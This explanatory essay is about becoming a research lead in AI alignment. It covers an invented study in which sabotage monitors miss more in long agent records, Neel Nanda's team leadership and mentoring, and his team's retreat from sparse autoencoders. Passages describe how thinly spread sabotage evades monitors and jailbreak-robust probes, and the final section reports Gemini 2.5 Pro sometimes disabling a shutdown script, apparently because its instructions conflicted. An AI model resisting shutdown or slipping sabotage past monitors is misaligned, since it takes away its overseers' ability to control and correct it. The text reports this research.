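# From individual contributor to research lead in AI alignment

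## What a research lead does that a contributor does not

AI alignment research aims to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Some of it is theory, meaning mathematics and argument about systems that do not exist yet, but most of the jobs are in experimental work on current models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists typical topics in a job advert, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. They include scalable oversight, which means keeping a model helpful and honest after it surpasses the people who check its work, and AI control, which means designing safeguards that work even in adversarial conditions. Researchers also deliberately build misaligned models, called model organisms, to study how alignment fails.

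An individual contributor (contributor, for short) is a researcher or engineer who mainly produces their own work and is not responsible for directing others. A research lead chooses research questions, turns them into projects and directs the people working on them, with or without formal authority. Most writing about the difference is career advice or job advertisements, which reflect what practitioners believe and what employers want, and very little of it reports measurements.

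### One project, from worry to paper

The following project and its results are invented, but the project's size is realistic. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies how well people and AI models judge the proposals that researchers pitch to fellows in Anthropic's four-month fellowship. It reports that these proposals call for one or two people and up to $15,000 of computing a month.

A company lets AI agents write code on its internal systems. A second, cheaper model, called a monitor, reads the record of each agent's actions and flags anything that looks like sabotage. A research lead at a nonprofit notices that published tests of monitors use records of about fifty actions, while agents now run for thousands. Nobody has asked her to look into this, and she has two other ideas she likes as much. She chooses to study the monitors after asking, for each idea, whether the answer would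 change what a company does, whether somebody else will find it anyway, and whether two people could find it in four months.

She turns the worry that long records might hide sabotage into a two-page plan to test a specific claim. The claim is that a monitor which catches most planted sabotage in short records catches far less when the same sabotage is in a long one. The team will plant the same four hundred acts of sabotage in records of five lengths, with the monitor's threshold set so that it wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent records at every length. If the catch rates at the shortest and longest lengths are within five percentage points after a month, the team will stop and publish a short note. She leaves out the question of why monitors miss sabotage, which interests her more but could easily take a year.

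Two contributors join at this point, and they make dozens of decisions without her, such as which coding tasks to use, how many runs to do at each length, and which bug to chase first. One of them pastes the sabotage into finished records and gets a steep drop in the first week, but doesn't trust it because the pasted actions mention files that appear nowhere else in the record. In a short record the monitor may be catching that mismatch instead of the sabotage, and in a long record the mismatch is easier to miss. So she has the agent carry out the sabotage itself, midway through its task. The rerun takes nine days. The catch rate still drops, but by less, from 88 percent in the shortest records to 61 percent in the longest.

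In the third month the other contributor finds that most of the drop disappears if the monitor reads the record in short pieces. The paper could now warn about the problem, present a fix or investigate the cause, but the team has time for only one, and the contributors disagree about which. The lead decides to test the fix against the case most likely to break it, sabotage spread so thinly that no single piece looks wrong, and the fix fails. She also decides that the team will claim in the paper that reading in pieces restores detection of sabotage that happens in one place, and that the experiment provides no evidence about sabotage a model might devise for its own ends, because the team told the agent what to do. The contributors write up the methods, draw the figures and release the code. For the follow-up study, the lead asks one of them to write the two-page plan and only comments on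 it.

### Four abilities, and research taste

The lead's first ability is choosing problems on her own. Outsiders have trouble seeing this ability because she could have produced the same paper if someone had handed her the two-page plan. In late 2025, MATS, whose fellowship pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It reported that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who executes well under close supervision.

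The second ability is scoping, which means turning a broad question into a project with a defined claim, experiments, staff, a time limit and conditions for stopping. Much of this is leaving things out, including the work the lead would most enjoy.

A lead's third job is running a project with several people, which includes dividing the work, noticing when a result has changed the question, and making the decision when the team disagrees. A research manager at the London Initiative for Safe AI argues in a 2026 essay, *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders*, that a leader must be clear about the reasons for a task and flexible about the task, because the initial plan always rests on too little information. This fits the pasted sabotage episode, in which the contributor could see the flaw because she knew what the drop was supposed to prove. With only a list of tasks, she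 might have marked the item as done.

The fourth ability is developing others, which means giving people decisions slightly larger than the ones they have already made well, and then helping them see how those decisions turned out. The same essay treats researchers' development, ahead of their research output, as a manager's primary objective. A lead with a deadline will not always be able to follow that order. In the invented project, the lead would have written the follow-up plan faster herself.

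All four depend on research taste, which is good judgement about which problems, directions and experiments are worth the time. Early definitions were narrower. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, described taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. By late 2025, MATS was also using the word for scoping and prioritizing. The wider sense is more useful because a project needs the same sort of judgement at every level. The lead used it when she chose monitors over her other two ideas and when she tested the fix where it was weakest. The contributor used it when she distrusted a result that looked good.

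The levels differ in how soon anyone finds out whether the judgement was right. The contributor knew in nine days. Testing a research idea often takes months, according to Olah, so a researcher learns only a few times a year whether they chose a good problem. A contributor can therefore get a lot of practice at designing experiments and almost none at choosing what to study, which is one reason excelling at execution does not by itself prepare someone to lead. Olah suggests quicker ways to get feedback, such as asking a mentor to score a list of ideas from 1 to 10.

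### Where the distinction comes from

Rohin Shah (2021), who now heads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, introduced the distinction between leads and contributors to alignment career advice in *FAQ*, a page of answers for aspiring researchers. Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) adapted it into a longer guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, which says that leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors mainly by executing projects quickly. An experimental lead needs strong taste, strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning, and moderate programming skill. A contributor needs strong programming skill, moderate taste, and moderate knowledge of alignment. The roles overlap in Rogers-Smith's account, since leads still have to execute and contributors still have to choose how to move a project forward.

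The guide distinguished leads from contributors mainly because the people who ended up choosing and leading projects tended to have PhDs. Part of that pattern came from DeepMind, which then required a PhD for Research Scientists, the people it expected to lead. But the guide reported the same tendency at organizations with no such requirement, and suggested that PhDs teach research skills that are hard to pick up elsewhere. Self-selection would also explain it, because people who want to pick their own questions are more likely to start a PhD. Even then there were exceptions. In April 2022, the guide counted ten people without PhDs who were doing a lead's work and seemed clearly worth funding.

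That was the field as insiders saw it in 2021 and 2022, when it was much smaller. Current guidance has moved only part of the way. In 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career review from a nonprofit that advises on high-impact work, a lead's job is "proposing projects, managing a team and setting direction", and the vast majority of leads still have PhDs. The review adds that contributors can move into lead roles and that the boundary is "increasingly blurry" at some large labs. It isn't independent confirmation of the older picture, though. Rogers-Smith helped with the review, Shah was one of its reviewers, and parts of the text date from 2023. (How well a PhD trains people to lead is a separate matter from how many leads hold one.)

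In December 2025 Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that over the previous year or two his team had come to need people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who look for the optimal approach and write a paper about it. He still wanted taste and conceptual ability, partly because somebody has to build sound tests of whatever the team puts into Google's Gemini models. So a team that already knows what it wants done may benefit more from a good engineer than from another person with new research directions, even though leads are commonly assumed to be the scarce and valuable kind of researcher.

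### Titles and reporting lines

Job titles are a poor guide to who leads. In 2022, as Rogers-Smith described it, DeepMind separated Research Scientists from Research Engineers, while other labs called everyone a "Member of Technical Staff". DeepMind expected scientists to lead projects, but an engineer could also lead one after convincing a manager and some collaborators that it was worth doing.

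Job titles have since become an even less reliable guide to the work. In *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, an advert online in 2024, Anthropic said it had no boundaries between engineering and research and expected all technical staff to contribute to both. Its later advert used the combined title "Research Engineer / Scientist". Google DeepMind's safety team wrote in a 2026 hiring post that it now thinks of the role as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science. But the team's formal advert that July, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), still used the old title. An outsider learns more about someone's role by asking who chose the research question and who could have stopped the project.

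A research lead also doesn't have to be a people manager, who is formally responsible for others' hiring, performance, pay and development. The lead in the invented project could have done everything she did while both contributors reported to someone else, and the DeepMind engineer who talks colleagues into a project leads it through persuasion alone. Adam Gleave, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, describes a lead as someone with a distinctive research direction who can communicate it clearly and, eventually, supervise junior researchers on it. A lead can supervise their research without having any say over their salaries.

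The reverse arrangement also exists. MATS employs research managers to support its fellows and their mentors and to speed up the fellows' development and projects. These managers help with planning, progress and career problems, and leave the direction of the research to others. Someone can be very good at this job without ever having chosen a research question. Several organizations have separate career tracks for managing research and directing it.

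### Why the step is harder in alignment

Senior people in every science are expected to choose problems, but in alignment they have unusually little to check their choices against. An engineer trying to make a model run faster can measure the speed the same day. The invented team could measure how often a monitor catches planted sabotage, but not whether that sabotage resembles what a more capable model would attempt, and the value of the paper depends on that resemblance. *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, by members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, reports that many researchers they have met struggle to identify work they can do today that developers will find useful for making their future systems safe.

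Informed opinion on such questions can reverse within a few years, so a lead could spend a year on a view that many well-informed people share at the time and later reject. Shah told Wiblin that around 2022 or 2023 people liked the idea of adding more alignment research to models' training data, to make the models better assistants to alignment researchers. By late 2025, he said, opinion was closer to the opposite, because such text might teach a model the persona of a malicious AI or show it the safeguards it would need to evade.

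Teams can also miss valuable work by focusing on future systems. Google DeepMind's safety team concentrates on much more capable future systems because it expects that much of the work on current ones will not carry over. The team concedes in its hiring post that this focus has probably made it late to some valuable work on current systems.

Baig and colleagues come closest to measuring how far experienced people agree. They had an AI model write 135 research proposals and recruited ten alignment researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 percent of the time, which is about what chance would give. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was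 49 percent afterwards. Agreement rose to 68 percent only for judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about, and that figure rests on 65 comparisons.

In 17 percent of cases, the researchers disagreed because one of them had misread the proposal. The two largest identified causes, which closer reading does not remove, were different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize (23 percent), and different weights on importance, tractability and novelty (21 percent).

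The experiment has limits. The researchers mostly compared proposals that the same model had written in answer to the same question, and several rounds of filtering had already removed the obviously bad ideas. They sometimes scored work outside their own specialty. Baig and colleagues also ran no parallel test in another field, so their results can't show whether alignment researchers agree less than, say, biologists would. A new lead will often ask a trusted colleague whether an idea is any good, and the results do show that, for plausible proposals, a second colleague may well give the opposite answer. Colleagues can also agree and be wrong. A panel polled in 2022, for example, might have readily agreed on adding alignment papers to the training data.

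## Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind: becoming a lead and learning to supervise

Neel Nanda joined Google DeepMind to do his own research in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals of trained neural networks to work out what algorithms they have learned. A few months later his team's lead stepped down, and Nanda ended up taking over, though he had never been a manager. He had to start choosing problems for other people and, like any other alignment lead, had little to check his choices against. Most of the evidence about how it went is his own assessment, chiefly from an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, though he is frank about the role of luck and about his weak points.

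### How he got the job

Nanda graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in 2020 with an offer from Jane Street, a trading firm where he had interned. He didn't really know what AI safety researchers did all day, so he took a year to find out, reasoning that he could stop if it was terrible. *About Me* lists three internships that year, at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he didn't massively enjoy any of them, but they convinced him that the problem was real and that he could do useful work on it.

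Chris Olah then offered him a job at Anthropic, where he became roughly the fourth member of the interpretability team and fell in love with the subject. After that he worked on interpretability independently, and by 2023 he was at Google DeepMind. The Inside View's interview that year, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, introduces him as a research engineer.

When the lead stepped down, Nanda did not know whether he would be good at the job. He now tells the story as an example of saying yes to something scary when the downside is low. The downside was low for him, but his colleagues risked more, because a weak lead can set a whole team back a year.

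Wiblin, introducing the 2025 interview, writes that Nanda stepped up despite having no management experience. That is a little misleading, because he had already practiced much of what a research lead does. One topic of the 2023 interview is how mentoring nine people at once, through MATS, had helped his own research. Nine is about the size of the team he went on to lead. He had probably been steering other people's projects for some time before anyone at Google DeepMind reported to him, and what he lacked was experience as a people manager. (Wiblin also gives him four years at Google DeepMind. In the interview itself, four years is the length of his whole career in mechanistic interpretability, including his time at Anthropic.)

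Nanda still leads the team, which Google DeepMind now calls Language Model Interpretability. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, name him as its lead. His mentor page, MATS's *Neel Nanda*, gives his title as Senior Research Scientist, which doesn't indicate that he leads a team. Wiblin thought the team had eight members in July 2025. That December, eight people including Nanda signed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explained the team's change of research direction. Shah and Farquhar give no head count, so eight is only a rough figure for 2026.

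Nanda has let others direct some of the team's work. Arthur Conmy, one of his former MATS fellows, ran a new applied group that tried to get interpretability tools into Google's products. When the group was looking for its first recruit, the plan was for Nanda to be that person's people manager and for Conmy to be the research lead, who would run the work from day to day and usually have the final say on direction.

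### Six hours a week for eight people

Nanda has supervised many more people through MATS than on his own team. He takes on eight fellows roughly every six months, and MATS puts the total so far at about 60. He divides each group into four pairs, each working on one project, and meets each pair once a week for an hour and a half. He says he can fit those six hours into one evening.

Pairing saves Nanda a lot of time. Partners share a meeting, so each gets 90 minutes of discussion about their own project, while Nanda spends only 45 minutes per person. Meeting all eight separately for 90 minutes each would take him twelve hours. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, a page for applicants, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. One mentor listed there, who works on the theory of trustworthy AI systems, offers each fellow an hour alone plus a two-hour group meeting. With eight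 fellows, that would take ten hours a week.

Nanda spends far less time on each project than the fellows he supervises. MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week, so a pair works 960 hours over a twelve-week program. Nanda spends 18 hours on their project, just under 2 percent as much.

Nanda thinks 18 hours can still matter because some research skills are slow to learn but quick to use. Researchers spend most of their week writing code, and they find out within minutes or hours whether it works. Prioritization and research taste take much longer to learn because feedback on them is rare, but someone who has them can hear about four possible next steps and say in a few minutes which one to spend the week on. He often advises newcomers not to worry about taste at first. They can rely on a mentor's taste while they learn the skills that are quicker to learn.

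Nanda spends most of his meetings with each pair on decisions. He helps them choose a problem, recognize a dead end and design an experiment that could settle a question, and he suggests other explanations for their results. He does not write their code and often does not read it, and he says he just hopes it isn't full of bugs.

The invented monitoring project shows how much this can miss. Suppose one of Nanda's pairs had run it, and neither of them had distrusted the steep drop in the first week. They would have brought him a graph. If he had asked how the sabotage got into the records, their answer would have exposed the problem with pasting it in. But if a bug in the code that set the monitor's threshold had caused the drop, they probably would not have found it by discussing the experiment's design. Because the meetings are weekly, a pair that takes a wrong turn the day after seeing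 Nanda can also spend most of a week on it.

Other people have to fill these gaps. Each fellow has a partner who knows the project equally well and can read the code. Fellows can message their mentor between meetings. MATS's research managers also meet most fellows every week, though debugging experiments is not their job.

### Choosing people who can work alone

Fellows get only 90 minutes of supervision in a 40-hour week and have to manage the rest of their time themselves. Nanda therefore tries to pick people who can already work fairly autonomously and who have decent prioritization and taste.

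Nanda chooses whom to supervise by seeing how they do research. Applicants to a 2025 round spent about twelve hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent him a write-up. The best candidates then enter a five-week online phase that ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and their performance in the sprint largely decides who continues. For the next round, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists about 32 places in the online phase and about eight in the twelve-week program that follows. By the time Nanda commits to someone, he has seen them do research with a partner and very little supervision, as the program will require.

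Autonomy is different from experience in the field. In one recent cohort, five of his eight fellows had done hardly any interpretability research before. Some people below the cutoff could also do the research. Nanda helped eight to ten people from the same cohort who had not gone past the online phase write papers based on their sprint projects. The limit of eight depends at least as much on how much time he has in the evenings as on the candidates.

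This selection makes it hard to judge Nanda as a supervisor. Wiblin says seven of Nanda's roughly 50 mentees do important work at frontier AI companies and several more have government or regulatory roles. But people who win a contest like this one might have done well under another mentor, or with none. To separate the effect of his supervision from that of selection, someone would have to follow similar candidates who didn't get the weekly meetings.

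Mentors who want to make more of the decisions themselves can select fellows differently. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* describes how Conmy now supervises his own fellows. He holds an hour-long group meeting each week, fairly often arranges extra meetings, and helps with research obstacles in between. He likes to be closely involved, and says he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. He therefore looks mainly for speed, though he also values good judgment about next steps. A fellow who executes quickly but often picks the wrong next step might do better with Conmy than with a less involved mentor, because Conmy would notice sooner.

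### When fellows don't leave

Nanda admits that he isn't very good at getting people to move on. At the time of the 2025 interview he had about 16 fellows instead of eight, which he called "kind of an issue." Meeting all eight pairs would have taken twelve hours a week instead of six. To stay within six, he would have had to cut each meeting to 45 minutes, and a pair can easily spend that long just explaining what they did that week.

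The program's calendar explains much of the backlog. MATS funds extensions of six to twelve months after the main program, and in recent cohorts it accepted about 80 percent of the fellows who applied for one. A fellow who does the twelve-week program and an extension stays for roughly nine to fifteen months. A mentor who takes on eight people every six months and keeps each for a year will have 16 at any given time. To stay at eight, he would have to keep people for only about six months on average, or take on fewer.

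Some of them have good reasons to stay, such as a paper to finish. But someone who still brings every important choice to the same mentor after a year has had little practice making those choices alone.

### Advising the company

Supervising fellows prepared Nanda for choosing problems and steering projects, but not for dealing with a large company. Authority in such a company belongs to many busy people, who are each responsible for protecting something different and often rely on advisers. He says people outside tend to imagine a single decision maker with a single aim.

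Nanda now thinks he was badly wrong to assume that somebody was probably already working on any safety measure worth having, and that nobody would allow one that wouldn't make money. A stock market has many people whose only job is to spot mispriced shares, but a company rarely employs anyone to look for missed opportunities across the whole organization. Plenty of useful safety work would meet no opposition but won't happen for a long time unless a safety team does it.

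One way for a lead to make an AI company safer is to become what Nanda calls a neutral, trusted technical adviser. The lead has to find out who makes the decisions and earn a reputation with them for knowing the subject and not being ideological. A good adviser also says when a fear is exaggerated as well as when it is justified, because people stop listening to someone who calls everything dangerous. This work takes a lot of time away from research. Nanda's example is his own manager, Rohin Shah, whom he considers very influential in making Google DeepMind safer.

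Shah's whole team takes a similar position. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say they prefer "knowledge over advocacy." When researchers were arguing about whether it is safe to train a model on its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), the team studied when such training is risky instead of building demonstrations of it going wrong. Farquhar and Shah accept that advocacy is sometimes important and that it would be bad if everyone worked their way.

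Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, is more skeptical that technical people can influence companies from the inside. As Wiblin relayed her view to Nanda, many of them join hoping to influence management decisions, but doing so takes specialized skill in consultation and consensus-building, and they spend most of their time on research. Nanda saw some truth in this, but said most people on a safety team don't need the skill. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and everyone else strengthens their case with evidence and working code. That division of labor is reasonable, but it makes becoming a lead harder, because a contributor can do excellent work for years without practicing how to deal with the rest of the company.

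Outsiders cannot easily check how much the advisers achieve. The praise for Shah comes from someone who reports to him. Advisers also have a reason to pick their disagreements carefully, because they have influence only as long as people keep asking for their opinions, and outsiders never learn which objections the advisers decided not to raise.

The work the company has put into use is firmer evidence. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commits it to preparing safeguards before its models reach certain levels of dangerous capability. Nanda likes such frameworks because they create "managed crises," with the urgency of a real crisis but none of the damage. He gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro. After it triggered an early warning for offensive cyber capabilities, there was a lot of energy for developing safeguards. Shah and Farquhar report that the early start was particularly useful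 for getting probes into production. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, for example to detect misuse, and adding one meant changing many parts of the infrastructure.

### Four tests for production use

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into a production model care about perhaps four things. He drew this list from what he had learned in the applied work, so it may not match any official procedure at Google.

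A technique has to solve the problem it is meant to solve, and the decision makers have to agree that the problem matters. Getting that agreement can be the harder part for a safety team, which often works on problems that current models barely have.

The technique must not have bad side effects. Nanda gives the example of a monitor that stops a model from helping with cybercrime, which would be useless if it often flagged ordinary requests. He says papers often fail to check for this. The invented monitoring project did check, and set its monitor to flag 1 percent of innocent records, but even that rate could be far too high for a product. Suppose ten million requests arrive in a day and 100 of them are malicious. A monitor that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,100 will be correct.

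The next consideration is running cost. Adding some examples to a model's training data barely changes the cost of running it, but having a second large model read every request is very expensive.

The difficulty people most often forget is implementation. Anthropic once made a version of Claude constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening that concept inside the model. Nanda imagines doing the same to Gemini with the concept of being ethical. The extra arithmetic would be trivial, but somebody would have to change the highly optimized code that serves the model, which many other teams use. Each team would have to work out whether the change could break something of theirs, and some would resist it just to avoid the trouble. A classifier that only reads the model's text output is much easier to add, while a new model architecture is much harder because it affects nearly everybody,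 including the people who train the model.

A lead who knows the four tests will scope projects differently. If two techniques work about equally well, the one that doesn't require changes to the serving code is much more likely to be used, even if the other makes a more interesting paper. Nanda also recommends arriving with the code already written. A busy engineer can accept a finished change more easily than build something based on a promise.

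He also looks for techniques that people want for present-day reasons. A company might start reading its models' chains of thought to catch reward hacking, where a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. Once that system exists, adding a check for more dangerous behavior is a small change. The risk is that a team ends up working only on problems the company already has. Nanda replies that the tests apply to production, not research. His team can choose to start on something it expects others to find urgent in six or twelve months.

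Leads outside the companies face the same four tests but know less about them, because companies don't publish some of the evaluations that matter internally. Nanda advises these leads to direct their evidence to the company's safety team, which can then make the case internally, and to talk to its members throughout a project. He suggests writing to a recent hire, because senior people like Shah rarely have time to help.

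### Luck, and two other leads

Nanda attributes his success mostly to luck, and the growth of his field supports this. Only a handful of people worked on mechanistic interpretability when he started. In the 2023 interview he put the number at 30 to 50, and two years later Wiblin spoke of hundreds. In a field growing that fast, he says, a person can quickly become one of the most experienced researchers for reasons only loosely related to ability. Anyone starting now has hundreds of people ahead of them. He was also lucky that there was a vacancy on his team.

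Nanda did make himself easy to find. He built TransformerLens, a widely known software library for interpretability, and posted long, unedited videos of himself reading papers. He calls this maximizing his "luck surface area." It may well have helped, but other people presumably did similar things without a lead stepping down at the right moment, and they aren't interviewed about it on podcasts. Nanda told listeners to take his advice with "a mountain of salt."

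Conmy did MATS under Nanda and then joined him at Google DeepMind, so Nanda had already seen how he worked. The applied group Conmy ran there was new, so nobody had to leave for him to become a lead. He has since moved to Anthropic, and MATS lists him as a research engineer there.

According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Joseph Bloom heads the Model Transparency team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He used to maintain TransformerLens, wrote another interpretability library and, like Nanda, has mentored newcomers through a training program. Bloom was also one of Nanda's fellows. His route and Conmy's differ from Nanda's, but neither is independent of him.

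Nanda says that managing researchers is a very different skill from being a good researcher. He says famous supervisors are often the worst because they are too busy or never learned to be patient with people. He enjoys supervising, which he thinks many researchers do only grudgingly. He recommends that people thinking of joining a team ask its members, in a setting where they are likely to be honest, how much time their supervisor gives them and what they would change.

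Public comments on his own supervision don't meet that standard. Bloom's endorsement, on a MATS recruiting page, praises the program for teaching people fast and giving them a network, but doesn't mention Nanda. Nanda says past fellows have told him that he is good at finding flaws and generating ideas, and that he is invested in their projects. They have also told him that he can be fairly blunt and expects people to work independently, which fits a mentor who sees them for 90 minutes a week. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports the closest thing to a systematic check, a survey covering all of the program's mentors together. Fellows rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38 percent called it the most valuable part of the program.

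## Why Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped a research direction

Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into concepts people can recognize. In March 2025 the team published disappointing test results and announced that it would mostly stop developing the technique. That December it explained a broader change in how it chooses problems. The test results are measurements, but the reasons for stopping are the team's own account, written afterwards, and may make the decision look tidier than it did at the time.

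### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, usually thousands, which researchers call activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret. The leading explanation in 2024 was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has activations, so each activation contributes a little to many unrelated concepts. On this view, a concept is a direction, a particular combination of all the activations.

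A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find those directions. It converts the activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers called latents. There are often about 100,000 latents, and nearly all of them are zero for any given word. Each latent has its own direction. The SAE multiplies the direction of each active latent by that latent's value and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training adjusts the SAE, over billions of words, to make this total as small as possible:

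‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a penalty for each active latent, and researchers choose λ to set its strength.

Researchers don't choose in advance which concepts an SAE will find. They work out what each latent stands for from the text where it is active, so they can discover things they didn't expect. In 2023, a team at Anthropic and a group of MATS researchers each showed that people could interpret many latents. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's team, studying a tiny model, found three separate latents for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One was active on ordinary text encoded in Base64 but not on random gibberish. If the technique kept working on larger models, researchers might be able to see what was happening inside a model, including a plan to deceive them that they had not known to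 look for.

The formula rewards having few active latents, which doesn't guarantee sensible concepts. Suppose one latent stands for words that start with E and another for the word "elephant." Both should be active on "elephant," but the SAE can avoid one λ penalty by storing the first letter in the elephant latent and leaving the E latent off. The E latent then means "starts with E, except for elephant and some other words," so anyone who uses it to find words that start with E will miss some.

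Training SAEs also takes a lot of storage and computing. One set that the team released for other researchers took about 20 million gigabytes of storage and roughly as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### A test on harmful prompts

In early 2024 the team's main measure of progress was how accurately an SAE could copy activations with a given number of active latents. The copies got better, but nobody knew how good a copy had to be before it would help catch a deceptive model. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned that much in the first half of 2024.

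The team then started asking whether SAEs could do anything useful. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that if SAEs were going to help with very hard problems later, they should already make something new possible. The team wanted an objectively scored task that people outside interpretability cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage.

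The team chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. A detector had to flag harmful requests even if they included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. The team trained its detectors on prompts with four jailbreaks and tested them on two others. It also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 of the same kinds for validation, and 3,850 from other datasets, with the new disguises, for testing.

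The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results. It takes almost no compute to run. The SAE detectors could use only one or a few latents. The team predicted that these detectors would do better than the probe on new jailbreaks, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

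The linear probe instead generalized better than the detectors built from SAE latents. The team scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. This was partly because the SAE's copy of the activations left out relevant information. A linear probe using the copy scored 0.048 lower on new prompts than one using the original activations, but less than 0.002 lower on familiar ones.

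The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's replies in conversations, which might have put them at a disadvantage. The team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two kinds of prompt was for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data, which presumably improved the linear probe as well. Smith and colleagues admit that this biases the comparison against SAEs, though they think simpler methods would have found the flaw eventually. Nanda also warns against reading too much into the 0.999, because people hadn't had much chance to attack such probes and would start trying once a company relied on them.

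### Deciding to stop

Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone was enough to change direction. But other groups had reported poor results using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried SAE probes on a wide variety of datasets and found that simple baselines could match them. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote that paper, so it was not independent evidence. There were few clear successes, mostly on rather contrived problems. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

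Several failed tests can be strong evidence together even if each is weak alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lead thinks there is a 30 percent chance that SAEs are a breakthrough. A breakthrough would fail half of the practical tests, because some tasks wouldn't suit it, while an ordinary technique would fail 90 percent. One failure would lower the lead's estimate to 19 percent, and four independent failures would lower it to 4 percent. The real tests shared people and methods, so they should have lowered the team's estimate by less.

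By 2025 the team had better things to do than pursue a 4 percent chance of a breakthrough, though even that chance might have been worth pursuing otherwise. Models had begun to recognize when they were being tested and to game their training, and researchers had learned to build models with hidden goals to practice on.

The team could therefore stop without proving that the technique had failed. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They would return to SAEs if they found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

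The time and computing already spent on SAEs should not have affected the decision, but people who have spent a year on something want it to work. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers from the Kantamneni study recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win." They repeatedly believed promising early results, but the gains disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline. A lead can reduce this risk by choosing the baseline and the stopping rule before the results come in, as the lead in the invented monitoring project did. Nanda's team had no natural place to set a stopping rule for the copying score, because the score could always go up a little more.

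Past work mattered in one respect. The SAEs the team had already trained took few resources to use, so it made sense to keep them as a tool while doing less work on new ones.

The change was harder on some researchers than others. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team argues that most of its skills carry over. Designing a careful experiment on a model's internals, for instance, is not very different from choosing a revealing edit to a prompt. Expertise in training SAEs carries over less well. The team had designed its own type of SAE and was still improving it. It published the latest improvement as a rough note, and one researcher said they would probably have checked it more thoroughly if the work had continued. In the discussion under a comment by Marks, another co-author said they had moved on to evaluations and other work with model internals, and had become less optimistic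 about interpretability in general.

Researchers elsewhere had learned the same skills, partly because teams like this one had made SAEs popular. Nanda says he wrote the March announcement slightly provocatively to help move the field away from SAEs, and that people often misunderstood him to mean that they were useless.

### Proxy tasks

The approach the team announced on December 1, 2025 starts with what it calls a North Star, a goal that would help make very capable AI safe but that researchers usually can't test yet. The team then chooses a proxy task that it can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the team that it had come closer to the North Star, and copying activations more accurately doesn't meet this standard.

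The team then starts with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought, and builds something complicated only if those fail. When it has no proxy task, it explores freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. If the researchers can't find a task that confirms what they have learned, they try another approach or project. The team recommends extending the period at most once.

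One of the team's own examples began with a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that seemed to resist being turned off. It was solving a series of math problems in a computer terminal when it received a warning that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

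This could have been an early sign of self-preservation. The team's North Star was to tell whether behavior that looks misaligned really is, and its proxy task was to explain this case well enough to predict what would stop the behavior. The researchers began by reading the chain of thought, because applying elaborate tools to such a large model would have been expensive. Gemini appeared confused, because it had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both.

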